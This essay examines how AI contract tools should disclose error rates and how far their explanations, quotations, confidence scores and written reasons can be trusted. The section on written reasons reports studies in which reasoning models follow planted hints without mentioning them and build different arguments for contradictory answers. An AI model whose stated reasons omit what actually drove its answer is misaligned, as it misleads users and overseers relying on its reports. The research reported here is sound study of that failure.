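# Explanation, disclosure and human override as safeguards in AI contract tools

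## What a tool should disclose about its accuracy and limits

A contract tool, meaning software that uses AI to extract, assess, compare, draft or approve contract terms, can be reliable at one task and poor at another. Software that correctly identifies the governing law in almost every agreement may still do badly on the renewal term. American professional guidance expects lawyers to understand the capabilities and limitations of the tools they use, which they can only do if someone has measured and documented those limitations. It is fairly clear by now what this documentation should contain, but less clear whether anyone has the necessary measurements, and the answer differs between kinds of contract work.

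### The contents of a useful disclosure

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) sets out fifteen requirements for a system that would evaluate legal AI. Williams drew them from the New York state court system's rules on AI, bar association reports, ethics guidance and training materials, treating these documents as evidence of what users need, as a software engineer treats interviews with a client. Williams had court filings in mind, but most of the requirements apply to contracts with little change. Together they describe what a disclosure (a statement to a user, client or other affected person about what a tool can and cannot do) should contain.

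The first thing a tool should disclose is its rate of wrong output for each task, and that rate must be measured. A single figure for the whole tool is not enough, because a lawyer decides how carefully to check each kind of finding separately. A finding is a single output about a single point, such as "liability is capped at twelve months' fees". The rate should also separate errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission, such as a misquoted clause or a wrong date, is visible in the output, and anyone with the contract open can catch it. An error of omission is something missing from the output that should be there, such as an indemnity the tool never flagged. Nothing in the output leads the reader to it, as Williams points out, and the only way to find it is to redo the work. Users therefore most need to be told the miss rate, because checking a tool's flags soon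 shows a lawyer how many are wrong but not how many indemnities the tool missed.

The disclosure should then describe the contracts used in the test, giving their type, governing law, language, length and physical state. Good results on clean text do not carry over to a 500-page scanned record, and many old leases and supplier agreements exist only as scans. Williams also asks for the version of the tool and for a new evaluation whenever the tool, the law or the test data change. Vendors revise these products every few months, and a model's behaviour can change under the same name.

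Finally, a tool's disclosures should cover the uses to avoid. New York's courts have identified some for their own judges and staff, in an interim policy that declares general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and legal research. Under that policy, approval by the court system's technology division means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task. Likewise, a contract vendor's security certificate does not show that the tool suits a particular task.

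The list rests on a standard idea from risk analysis, which breaks failure into how often it happens, how bad it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. Williams's central claim is that no body of evidence covers all three for legal AI. The New York State Bar Association concedes that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Williams argues that institutions that cannot find the evidence substitute procedures, such as a training course, a checklist, or a rule that someone must review the output. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi from June 2026, a lawyer filed documents citing cases that an AI tool had invented, even though the firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. The policy did not specify how much checking that tool needed on that task. Private pilots have a different weakness. A firm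 tries a tool on a handful of documents, likes the result and then relies on the tool, and nobody outside the firm learns what happened.

Williams allows one exception, the software that sorts litigation documents into relevant and irrelevant, which courts have accepted for over a decade. In that task the set of documents is closed, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and an error rate meaningfully answers the court's question. Williams argues that generated text has none of these properties.

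Some contract work, such as pulling the notice period out of 2,000 supplier agreements, is very similar to document review in litigation, while drafting a new indemnity is more like writing a brief. As one would expect, the evidence is generally better for extraction than for drafting.

### What "90% accurate" leaves out

An invented example can introduce the terms needed to read that evidence. A company runs a tool over 1,000 contracts to find uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses with no upper limit. Fifty contracts contain one. The tool finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the other 950.

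| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped indemnity | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No uncapped indemnity | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of relevant items that the tool finds, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, here 45 out of 83, or 54%. Overall accuracy is the share of all contracts the tool handled correctly, including the 912 it was right not to flag, here 957 out of 1,000, or 95.7%. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures, but overall accuracy is the least informative, because a tool that never flagged anything would be right about 950 contracts and score 95%.

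The two kinds of error take the lawyer very different amounts of work to correct. Clearing the 38 false flags means opening all 83 flagged contracts, while finding the five missed indemnities means reading the 917 contracts the tool did not flag. Spot checks help less than people tend to assume, because a random sample of 100 of those 917 contracts has a 56% chance of containing none of the five.

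Precision also depends on how common the clause is in the contracts under review. Suppose the same tool, with the same recall and the same 4% false-flag rate, reviews 1,000 contracts, of which only ten have an uncapped indemnity. It will find nine of them and wrongly flag about 40 other contracts, so fewer than one flag in five will be right. If 200 of the 1,000 have an uncapped indemnity, 85% of the flags will be right. A precision figure is therefore of little use to the next user unless the disclosure also includes how common the clause was in the test set.

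The vendor should also disclose the size of the test. If it calculated "90%" from 50 contracts with the clause, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the tool could easily miss two of the next 50 such clauses, or ten. Giving the raw counts takes the vendor no extra work and lets the reader see this uncertainty.

For the invented tool, a disclosure that a lawyer could act on might look like this (every entry is made up):

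| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Finding uncapped indemnities |
| Misses | 5 of 50 |
| False flags | 38 of 950 |
| Contracts tested | Supply and software agreements in English, under English and New York law; no leases, no consumer terms |
| Length and format | 5 to 80 pages, digital text; no scans |
| Version and date | Release 4.2, March 2026; results lapse when the underlying model changes |
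| Tester | The vendor; two outside lawyers supplied the right answers |
| Where the misses were | Four of the five sat in a schedule, outside the main text |
| Do not use for | Certifying that a contract has no uncapped indemnity |

### What researchers have measured for contracts

An early measurement that still influences the discussion concerns legal research, not contracts. By Williams's account, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) found that commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. The tests predate the paper's 2025 publication, since the American Bar Association cited the work in its 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI. They covered a few products on one set of research questions, and the figure is now out of date. A disclosure about a contract tool should not include it.

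Better figures are available for extraction. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 24 contracts from American securities filings, asking each model for 26 items, such as the parties, the renewal term and the limitation of liability. At least two lawyers had labelled each contract, and a senior lawyer had settled disagreements, producing 508 correct answers to score against. The last column below is F1, which combines precision P and recall R into a single score, 2PR/(P + R).

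| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 81.2% | 87.4% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.3% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 86.2% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 85.5% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.3% | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6% | 90.2% | 77.9% |

Olava Extract, which has the highest F1, belongs to Onit, the company that employs the researchers. A lawyer who mostly fears missed terms would prefer GPT-5.4, which has the lowest F1 but the highest recall, with about 50 misses out of 508 against about 70 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, nearly a third of what GPT-5.4 extracted did not match the lawyers' labels. Which model is better depends on whether someone is going to check every extracted answer anyway.

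Scores vary far more between items than between models. Onit's own tool had a perfect F1 on termination for convenience and 99% on the parties' names, but 57% on the renewal term and 46% on how often payments fall due. Most of the other models also scored lowest on those last two. Some of the smaller differences between models are meaningless. On exclusions from liability, Onit's tool scored 91.7% and the leader 95.8%, a difference of one contract out of 24. The team ran each contract once and computed no confidence intervals. They used only documents in which a preliminary pass had found at least 22 of the 26 items, so the test provides little evidence about contracts that lack many of those terms. The test included no contracts under 10,000 tokens (very roughly 7,500 words).

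*ContractEval* (2025), which tested 19 models on clause-by-clause review, measured omission more directly. It counted how often a model answered that there was no related clause when there was one, and called this rate "laziness". A tool's disclosure needs to include this rate, under a more neutral name.

Results get worse when the task moves from finding a named clause to noticing that something is wrong. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, used AI to plant flaws in real contracts from two public collections, producing more than 7,500 altered documents. The flaws were ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, broken structure and contradictions, and each type had one version that conflicted with the rest of the document and another that conflicted with the law. Four models then had to say whether a document contained any discrepancy. On one of the collections,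 Gemini 2.5 Flash caught over 90% of the altered contracts in every category, but its precision was about 49% and its overall accuracy about 48%. These figures are possible only if the model answered "yes" for more than nine documents in ten. A brochure that reported only recall would have made the model look much more reliable than it was.

Some models had particular trouble detecting when a contract lacked terms required by law. On the harder collection, GPT-4o-mini reached an F1 of about 32% for such omissions and Llama 3.3 about 9%. When the models had to name the law that a clause broke, even the best matched the right law less than 14% of the time. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced misses but increased false alarms. Because a model's error rate changes with its instructions, a disclosure should cover the product as shipped, not just the model inside it.

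These models are old and mostly small, and the newer ones in Onit's test would presumably do better. A deeper worry is that three language-technology researchers, not lawyers, checked a quarter of the planted flaws, while one legal expert looked over the categories. Skill at finding planted problems may also be a poor guide to skill at review. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which describes a small open model for Japanese law, found that skill at the first did not carry over to the second. The model had to review clauses from official model contracts against checklists drawn from the official commentary, which focuses on matters such as how a term affects a start-up's later sale or stock-market listing. One version covered 24% of the checklist points on clauses held back from training, but scored 83% for drafting a whole contract from a term sheet. Review was the model's weakest skill, and it did worst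 on clauses tilted against the client, where a client most wants help.

Williams's doubts should apply most strongly to drafting. Anna Guo and colleagues at LegalBenchmarks.ai published *Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting* in September 2025. According to the legal technology site LawNext, they gave 13 AI tools and a group of in-house commercial lawyers the same 30 drafting tasks and judged whether each draft was reliable, meaning factually accurate and legally adequate. The lawyers, who averaged ten years' experience, produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The tools averaged 57%, ranging from 44% to 73.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best lawyer reached 70%, or 21 reliable drafts to Gemini's 22, so the headline result that a machine beat the best human rests on one task. The study had 450 outputs in all, which leaves only about two human drafts per task.

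The study's details are more useful for writing a disclosure than its ranking. In tasks with high legal risk, specialised legal tools raised an explicit warning in 83% of outputs, general-purpose tools in 55%, and the lawyers in none. Another task required combining a template, a term sheet and emails, with the company details in a screenshot. The human draft had the complete details, while every AI draft got them wrong or left some out, so a list of uses to avoid could include "Do not rely on party details taken from images." However, one lawyer typed a 10% penalty as 9%, an error no tool made.

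Guo and colleagues classed drafts as reliable or not, while Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, tried to grade how bad the defects were. They had four lightweight models draft clauses of 22 types for business, consumer and government contracts, with prompts aimed at 34 ways a clause can fail. A panel of three AI models scored each clause from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or likely to end in litigation) on nine dimensions, and the final grade was the worst of the nine scores. An average could hide a serious defect, such as a liability cap that does not exclude fraud, because a clause with eight scores of 1 and a single 4 averages 1.3.

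By that rule, 23.9% of the clauses were ready to use, 16.8% were generally safe, 36.3% were ambiguous or risk-prone, and 22.9% were problematic or potentially unenforceable (grade 4). Only seven of nearly 9,000 clauses received the worst grade. Consumer contracts did worst, with 27% of clauses at grade 4, compared with 19% for government contracts. Models also differed widely, with 42.6% of GPT-5.4 Nano's clauses ready to use, compared with 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's. People reviewed only about a tenth of the outputs, and the scoring wasn't tied to any one jurisdiction, even though grade 4 depends partly on enforceability, which varies by jurisdiction. Still, many of the reported defects are omissions, such as missing carve-outs or notice steps, in text that reads well.

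Williams's claim is too strong about the frequency of errors in contract work. Studies of extraction report error rates by task and by model, measured against lawyers' answers. It is also too strong to say that statistics cannot apply to generated documents because each one is unique, since both drafting studies sampled outputs across many prompts and got usable rates. Only one study has tried to measure severity, using AI judges and cheap models. Williams is right about detectability, the chance that a reviewing lawyer would catch a given error, because none of these studies measures it. Some tasks had not been evaluated at all until very recently. *ContractScrub*, which presents a benchmark for the last check of an agreement before signing, states that nobody had formally evaluated language models on that job before.

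The limited evidence available also goes out of date quickly. Onit's figures from May 2026 cover Claude Opus only up to version 4.6. By October, *XLaw-JP-27B* was using Claude Opus 5.5 to grade its results. Strictly speaking, a lawyer buying a tool built on the newer model has no published extraction score for it from Onit's test.

Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from sellers. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* (2026) describes a blind comparison, run by Ivo, on 19 contracts. A human attorney scored 4.56, Ivo's contract tool 4.52 and the general-purpose Claude for Word 3.50. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) draws on 3,282 head-to-head reviews of 11 systems and opens by concluding that general-purpose AI gets the most important provisions wrong. LegalOn sells a specialised alternative. Onit's paper also favours a specialised model. The LegalBenchmarks.ai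 team, testing other companies' products, found no meaningful advantage for specialised tools in reliability or usefulness. The tasks differ, so the conflicting results don't prove bias, but a disclosure should still name who ran the test and who chose the contracts.

Newer benchmarks are getting closer to real work, though vendors helped build both of the examples here. micro1 and the contract-review firm Crosby built RedlineBench around multi-round negotiations over software agreements, with scoring guides that attorneys wrote for each stage. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) lists another benchmark, from October 2026, by Ivo and micro1. It has 350 review tasks across five types of agreement and uses five attorneys' redlines, meaning their marked-up changes to the text, as the standard for comparison.

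### A second model as a checker

Vendors and law firms can respond to a known error rate by adding a second model to check the first. The second model will catch fewer errors if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with a different purpose.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested whether the rest of a contract reveals what a missing term would have said. They hid one important clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed in 2025 and 2026. Six models read the remaining text and a short description of a dispute, then chose among four versions of what the parties had agreed. They chose correctly 87% of the time, and each model scored between 84% and 92%. The pattern of the errors carries over to contract tools, but the error rates do not, because a reviewing model can see the clause, which makes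 review easier in that respect.

The errors were concentrated in a small number of contracts. All six models were right on 87 contracts, fifteen contracts accounted for about three quarters of the mistakes, and all six models got five contracts wrong. If each model had erred independently at the average rate of 12.6%, the chance of all six getting a given contract wrong would be 0.126 to the sixth power, or about four in a million. One would have to repeat the experiment about two thousand times to expect one such contract. On two of the five, the models gave the same wrong answer.

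A model-assisted check found that each of the five hidden clauses reversed a normal market or legal default. One licence, for example, let the licensee sublicense to anybody without asking. Across the whole set, the models scored 93.6% where the clause followed convention and 59.8% where it did not. Accuracy was 98% for promissory notes, which follow templates, and 61% for indemnification provisions. These results weaken the case for using a second model to catch what a review missed, because reviews are meant to find unusual terms. The lawyers in a companion experiment with three contracts showed some of the same weakness. They did worse than students and lay readers on a bottle-supply agreement with an unusual payment term, apparently because they expected the standard arrangement.

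Arbel and Hoffman put the average correlation between two models' errors at 0.54. For two models with the same error rate p and correlation r, the chance that both are wrong is p² + r·p(1 − p), or about 7.5% when p is 12.6%. So when the first model is wrong, a second model checking it is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 12.6% if their errors were independent.

The same arithmetic applies to the invented batch of 1,000 contracts, if we borrow the correlation from this rather different task. If two tools each miss 10% of uncapped indemnities and their errors are independent, both will miss 1%, or an average of half a contract out of 50. With a correlation of 0.54, both will miss nearly 6%, or about three contracts. Adding the second tool reduces the misses from five to about three, but also adds false flags. A vendor who advertises two-model verification should therefore publish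 the pair's combined miss rate, measured on the same contracts, rather than leave customers to multiply the two tools' separate rates.

Disagreement between models is still a useful signal that a person should review the result. Arbel and Hoffman suggest treating it that way in litigation. They say that a panel of models makes a result easier to contest and replicate but does not independently verify it. Agreement between models deserves less weight, especially for an unconventional term.

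Evidence from another legal task supports the same conclusion. In a 2026 study that Williams summarises, Liu and colleagues planted errors in the citations of legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The system with the highest recall caught 83% of the errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems easily caught cases that did not exist but missed wrong page references and misdescribed holdings, which a busy human checker would also be most likely to miss.

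### What warnings and AI labels do to readers

Even if the vendor publishes accuracy measurements, the lawyer may not behave differently. Whether the lawyer does probably depends on how specific the disclosure is.

The warning "AI can make mistakes, please check important information" applies equally to the 83 flagged contracts and the 917 unflagged ones, so a lawyer with one free afternoon can't use it to decide what to check and may start to ignore it. If the tool instead disclosed that "in testing, this tool missed one uncapped indemnity in ten, usually in a schedule", the lawyer would know to spend the afternoon on schedules. Williams uses the term "functional specificity", borrowed from research on automation, for trust that depends on what particular functions of a system can do rather than on the system's general reputation. A tool can also work better on contracts drafted by some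 parties than by others, which a general warning hides.

This argument rests on the content of the two sentences, and none of the contract studies above showed either one to a reviewer. Narayanan and Singh suggest that showing users risk levels and likely failure modes would reduce unwarranted trust, but they did not test this on anyone. A proper test would give two groups of lawyers the same contracts and the same tool output, with known omissions, and vary only the warning. It would have to count how often the lawyers accepted correct findings as well as how often they caught wrong ones, because a warning that made them reject everything would catch every error but be useless.

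Vendors have some reason to fear that disclosing a tool's miss rate would reduce users' confidence in it. In 2015 work on forecasting, not law, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. There is less sign of this in the LegalBenchmarks.ai survey of 72 lawyers, all of whom already used AI for legal work. Only 6% wanted perfect accuracy before they would use a tool, and 55% were comfortable with less than 90%, according to LawNext. When asked what would make them use AI more, 35% put easier verification first and 21% better accuracy.

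The simplest disclosure is a statement that AI wrote the text. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) tested how lawyers and law students respond to it in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*. Without using AI, they wrote two one-page acknowledgements of debt under Czech law, one brief and one more detailed. They labelled one "AI-generated" and the other "human-crafted", in coloured type at the top and bottom of the page. Thirty-three lawyers and 42 law students rated both documents for correctness and language on a scale of 1 to 5. The labels were swapped for about half the participants, so each text received ratings under both.

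| Average rating for correctness | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Brief document | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Detailed document | 4.44 | 4.87 |
| Both together | 4.21 | 4.69 |

Readers rated the same text almost half a point lower when they thought a machine had written it. When participants compared the two documents side by side, 35 rated the supposedly human one as more correct, seven preferred the supposedly machine-written one, and 33 rated them equal. The gap was larger among students (0.62) than among practising lawyers (0.31), but with this many participants, that difference could be due to chance.

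The experiment has several limits. It dates from early 2024, when many lawyers' experience of AI was short and often bad. Every participant saw both labels at once, which invited them to compare the two and perhaps to guess what the researchers were testing. There was no unlabelled version, so the results cannot show whether the AI label lowered ratings or the human label raised them. The ratings also measure trust rather than reliance, which is what people do with the document, so it is unknown whether these lawyers would have read the AI-labelled page more closely or refused to sign it.

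In the experiment, labelling a document as AI-drafted lowered its rating by half a point, but not because participants had found legal errors. The researchers had written both documents to meet the requirements of the Czech Civil Code, and every participant who commented on legal requirements did so favourably. Such a label doesn't help readers tell a sound document from an unsound one. Clients and counterparties who learn that AI drafted a clause would learn more if they were also told what a lawyer had checked and against what.

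## What an explanation of a contract finding can contain

A published miss rate describes how a tool performs over many contracts. A lawyer reading a single finding also needs to decide whether to believe it, and vendors offer explanations to help with that decision. An explanation is information that accompanies a finding and should show why the tool reached it or what supports it. Different kinds of explanation fail in different ways.

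An invented supply agreement illustrates the differences. Clause 12 limits the supplier's total liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. Clause 18, several pages later, provides that nothing in the agreement limits the supplier's liability for losing the customer's data. Neither clause mentions the other. A contract tool reports that "liability is capped at twelve months' fees". This is correct if a delivery is late, but not if the supplier loses the customer's data, which could easily cause the customer's largest loss.

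### Quotations, highlights and past examples

The simplest explanation is a quotation with a link to the clause. The model selects a supporting passage and the software displays it, ideally after checking that those exact words appear in the contract. This check catches invented text, but here the tool quotes clause 12 accurately, the link opens the right page, and the passage supports the finding. Because the quotation includes only supporting text, it doesn't show the reader clause 18, which counts against the finding.

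A second model checking the quotation would probably approve it too. The systems that Liu and colleagues tested on legal briefs often missed wrong page references, and *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) suggests why. The fourteen model configurations it tested caught only 37% to 61% of wrong page numbers in court opinions. They usually missed the others because they accepted a page on the same topic as support. Clause 12 is even harder for such a checker because it is on topic and does support the finding.

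An accurate quotation may also come from a passage the model did not use. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a small model answer questions from five passages, citing one for each sentence. They then copied four words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited and asked the question again. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set from the wider web, although the original passage was still available. Citations to contracts may have the same problem because contracts repeat stock phrases from clause to clause, but Khan and Bhuyan did not test contracts.

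Highlighting marks the words that most influenced the output. One common way to find them is to multiply input by gradient. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers and combines them into a score for each possible answer. Software can calculate how steeply the score for "capped" would rise or fall if one of those numbers increased slightly, and that slope is the gradient. Multiplying each number by its slope and adding up the results gives one score per word. In this made-up version each word has two numbers, where a real model uses hundreds or thousands:

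| Word | Its numbers | Slopes | Word's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "exceed" (clause 12) | 0.8 and −0.5 | 0.6 and −0.4 | 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68 |
| "the" (clause 12) | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01 |
| "nothing" (clause 18) | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.02 and −0.01 | 0.018 − 0.004 = 0.014 |

The word "Nothing" scores almost zero because the model in effect made no use of clause 18. The highlights therefore colour clause 12 but not clause 18, which is the clause that matters. The slopes also describe only the effect of small changes, so if the score for "capped" is already close to its maximum, even a word the finding depends on can have a slope near zero.

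Highlighting the right passage does not show that the model drew the right conclusion from it. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) used this calculation to highlight the top 5%, 10% or 20% of words in non-disclosure agreements. Comments from people who reviewed the model's mistakes suggested that the highlights had often marked the relevant passage anyway. A tool could highlight clause 18 and still wrongly report a cap. Lawyers may also reject the passages that software picks out. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports such disagreement in a study of human-rights judgments. The AI models used to judge the passages in that study were a poor substitute for the experts and often disagreed with each other about the same document.

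A tool can instead show training examples that resemble the contract or that most affected the finding. Similar examples are easy to find, but influential ones are harder because the software has to estimate how the output would have changed if a given example had counted for less in training, which requires access to the model and its training data. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues showed reviewers the three most influential examples. For the supply agreement, those might be three contracts with a twelve-month cap and no exception, the pattern that misled the tool. It would be more useful to show an example with the opposite outcome, which Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) call a comparative explanation in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*. A similar agreement where data loss is uncapped would at least prompt the lawyer to look for such a clause.

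### Confidence scores

There are two main ways to get a confidence score from a language model. One uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it wrote. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), which evaluates open models on legal documents including non-disclosure agreements, uses the average and the maximum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, where higher numbers mean more doubt. Suppose a model writes "twelve months' fees" and gives the three words probabilities of 0.60, 0.99 and 0.98. The negative logarithms are 0.51, 0.01 and 0.02. The average of 0.18 looks fairly safe, but the maximum of 0.51 shows the doubt about "twelve". The other way is to ask the model for a percentage, which works even when a vendor can't see the probabilities.

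Either score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the findings with a score of 90% are right. Stated percentages are often miscalibrated. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that eleven models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard tasks, such as logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and somewhat underconfident on easy ones. If contract work follows that pattern, a score of 90% is more reliable on an easy finding, such as the governing law, than on a hard one, such as an exception to a liability cap.

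ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models by the squared gap between confidence and outcome. A wrong answer given with 97% confidence costs 0.94, while the same answer at 60% costs 0.36. Someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% averages 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The paper stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two tied at 0.103 to three decimal places, so the failures at the bottom are the stronger result. The questions covered mental arithmetic, spatial puzzles and obscure facts, not law.

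A vendor can correct its tool's confidence scores against contracts that lawyers have labelled. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the model's raw scores by a constant. Raw scores of 4 for "capped" and 1 for "not capped" give 95% confidence, and dividing both by 2 reduces that to 82% without changing the answer. *Unknown is not normal* (2026), a study of clinical notes, used a more flexible correction to cut one model's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.8 percentage points to 0.2. But Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their model for non-disclosure agreements and found no correlation between its confidence and its accuracy.

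Some of the missing information may exist inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to the model's stated confidence. Reading that signal requires access to the model's internals, which most buyers of contract tools lack.

Even a calibrated score would not reveal clause 18. A tool can be right about 95% of liability caps overall but wrong about most of those with an exception elsewhere in the contract, so a score of 95% would be accurate on average but misleading for this agreement. Arbel and Hoffman's results on unconventional terms are evidence that this is a practical concern.

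### Counterfactuals and playbook rules

A counterfactual describes a change that would alter the outcome. For the supply agreement, a correct counterfactual is "if clause 18 were deleted, the finding would hold". It identifies the clause that defeats the finding and describes its effect, so it is the most direct of these explanations for a lawyer who has to negotiate.

Software can produce counterfactuals by deleting clauses one at a time and running the tool again, but this tests the tool rather than the contract. If the tool missed clause 18, on unlimited liability, it will report a liability cap with or without that clause. An engineer can still use that result, because the clause should have affected the finding.

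Deleting one provision at a time also fails when two provisions have the same effect. Suppose a schedule repeats the exception in clause 18. If the software deletes either one, a tool that reads both correctly will still report no cap for data loss, so neither appears to matter. Testing pairs would solve this, but a contract with 60 clauses has 1,770 pairs.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied this problem in rules on public benefits and computer access. In one test case, a family applying for American public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. A model explained the refusal by citing only the assets. That was true, but a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the applicant in the same position.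 The strongest models gave a workable explanation in 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons, and asking for every applicable rule helped most of the weaker models.

Arunkumar V used AI judges to check the explanations. The judges approved nearly all of them when asked whether the stated reasons were correct, but a strong judge was good at spotting the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. For a contract tool, the equivalent question is whether anything else in the agreement changes the result. Checking the accuracy of the quotation does not answer that question.

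A trace to a playbook rule shows how the tool got from the contract's terms to a recommendation. A playbook is an organisation's written list of the contract terms it prefers, will accept and will refuse. The trace might read "cap found: twelve months; rule 7 accepts twelve months or more; result: accept". If ordinary software applied rule 7, the trace records that step exactly and anyone can repeat it. The input is the weak point, because a language model extracted "twelve months" from clause 12 and applying the rule doesn't correct an extraction error.

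Whether the trace reveals clause 18 depends on whether the playbook has a separate entry for exceptions to the cap, and on what the tool enters when it finds none. In *Unknown is not normal*, a language model extracts facts from clinical notes and ordinary code calculates the risk score. In one set of 584 calculations, the notes contained enough information to settle the result only 52% of the time. Treating every missing fact as normal put 69% in the right risk category. Designers of contract tools must also choose how to treat missing facts, and a tool should never change "no exception found" to "no exception" because a field was empty.

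### Written reasons and what actually drove the answer

The most familiar explanation is a paragraph written by the model, such as "Liability is capped because clause 12 limits it to twelve months' fees and no other provision displaces that limit." The claim that no other provision displaces the limit is false, but a reader can't tell that from the wording.

Researchers distinguish between plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a reader, and faithful ones, which reflect what produced the output. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses two standard tests of faithfulness. The sufficiency test keeps only the text the explanation treats as important and checks whether the model gives the same answer. The comprehensiveness test removes that text and checks whether the answer changes, to find out whether the explanation left out other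 important text.

In the supply agreement, the quotation of clause 12 could pass both tests, because the tool reports a cap when given only clause 12 and does not report one when that clause is removed. The explanation is faithful because the tool relied on clause 12 alone, which is also why the finding is wrong. An explanation can also be unfaithful but legally sound. For example, a model might report unlimited liability for data loss because such exceptions are common, and only then find and cite clause 18.

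Several recent experiments have tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering mention what drove the answer. Researchers usually ask a question, ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and look at the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested twelve openly available models on 498 exam questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases, with individual models ranging from 40% to 90%.

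Models acknowledged Young's hints 54% of the time when the hint was an expert's opinion and 36% when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer. In a law firm, a partner's note that "the cap covers everything" or last year's review of the same supplier could similarly influence a finding whose written reasons cite only clause 12.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A second way of classifying the same responses raised the overall figure from 70% to 83%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, almost double its result in the earlier one, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. But under both classification methods, a substantial minority of responses left out the hint.

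Users of a contract tool may see only the final answer, which omitted the hint much more often than the reasoning did. By a rough keyword count, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. Young's interpretation that the models suppressed what they had recognised seems too strong, since the prompt told them to select an answer and did not ask what had influenced them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, sensibly distinguishes the presence of such words from faithfulness.

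Models also give inconsistent reasons without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and construct a different argument each time. It finds that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. A buyer could try this on a contract tool by asking in separate sessions whether liability for data loss is capped and whether it is unlimited. If the tool confidently answered "yes" to both and supported each answer with a quotation, that would suggest it can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

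There is also evidence in favour of written reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had five AI models predict the answers of 18 others on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

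(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 80% to 85% correct, the result is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

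That result appears to conflict with *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to how it reached the answer, and is therefore unlikely to be examining itself. Both could be right if the explanation draws on the same learned tendencies as the answer, since it could then help people predict the model's behaviour without recording how the model reached that answer. For a contract reviewer, it matters more that between 5% and 15% of the explanations in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues led all five predictors to the wrong answer. A tool's written reasons are worth reading for clues to how it behaves, but they are poor evidence that it considered clause 18.

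### Arguments with exceptions

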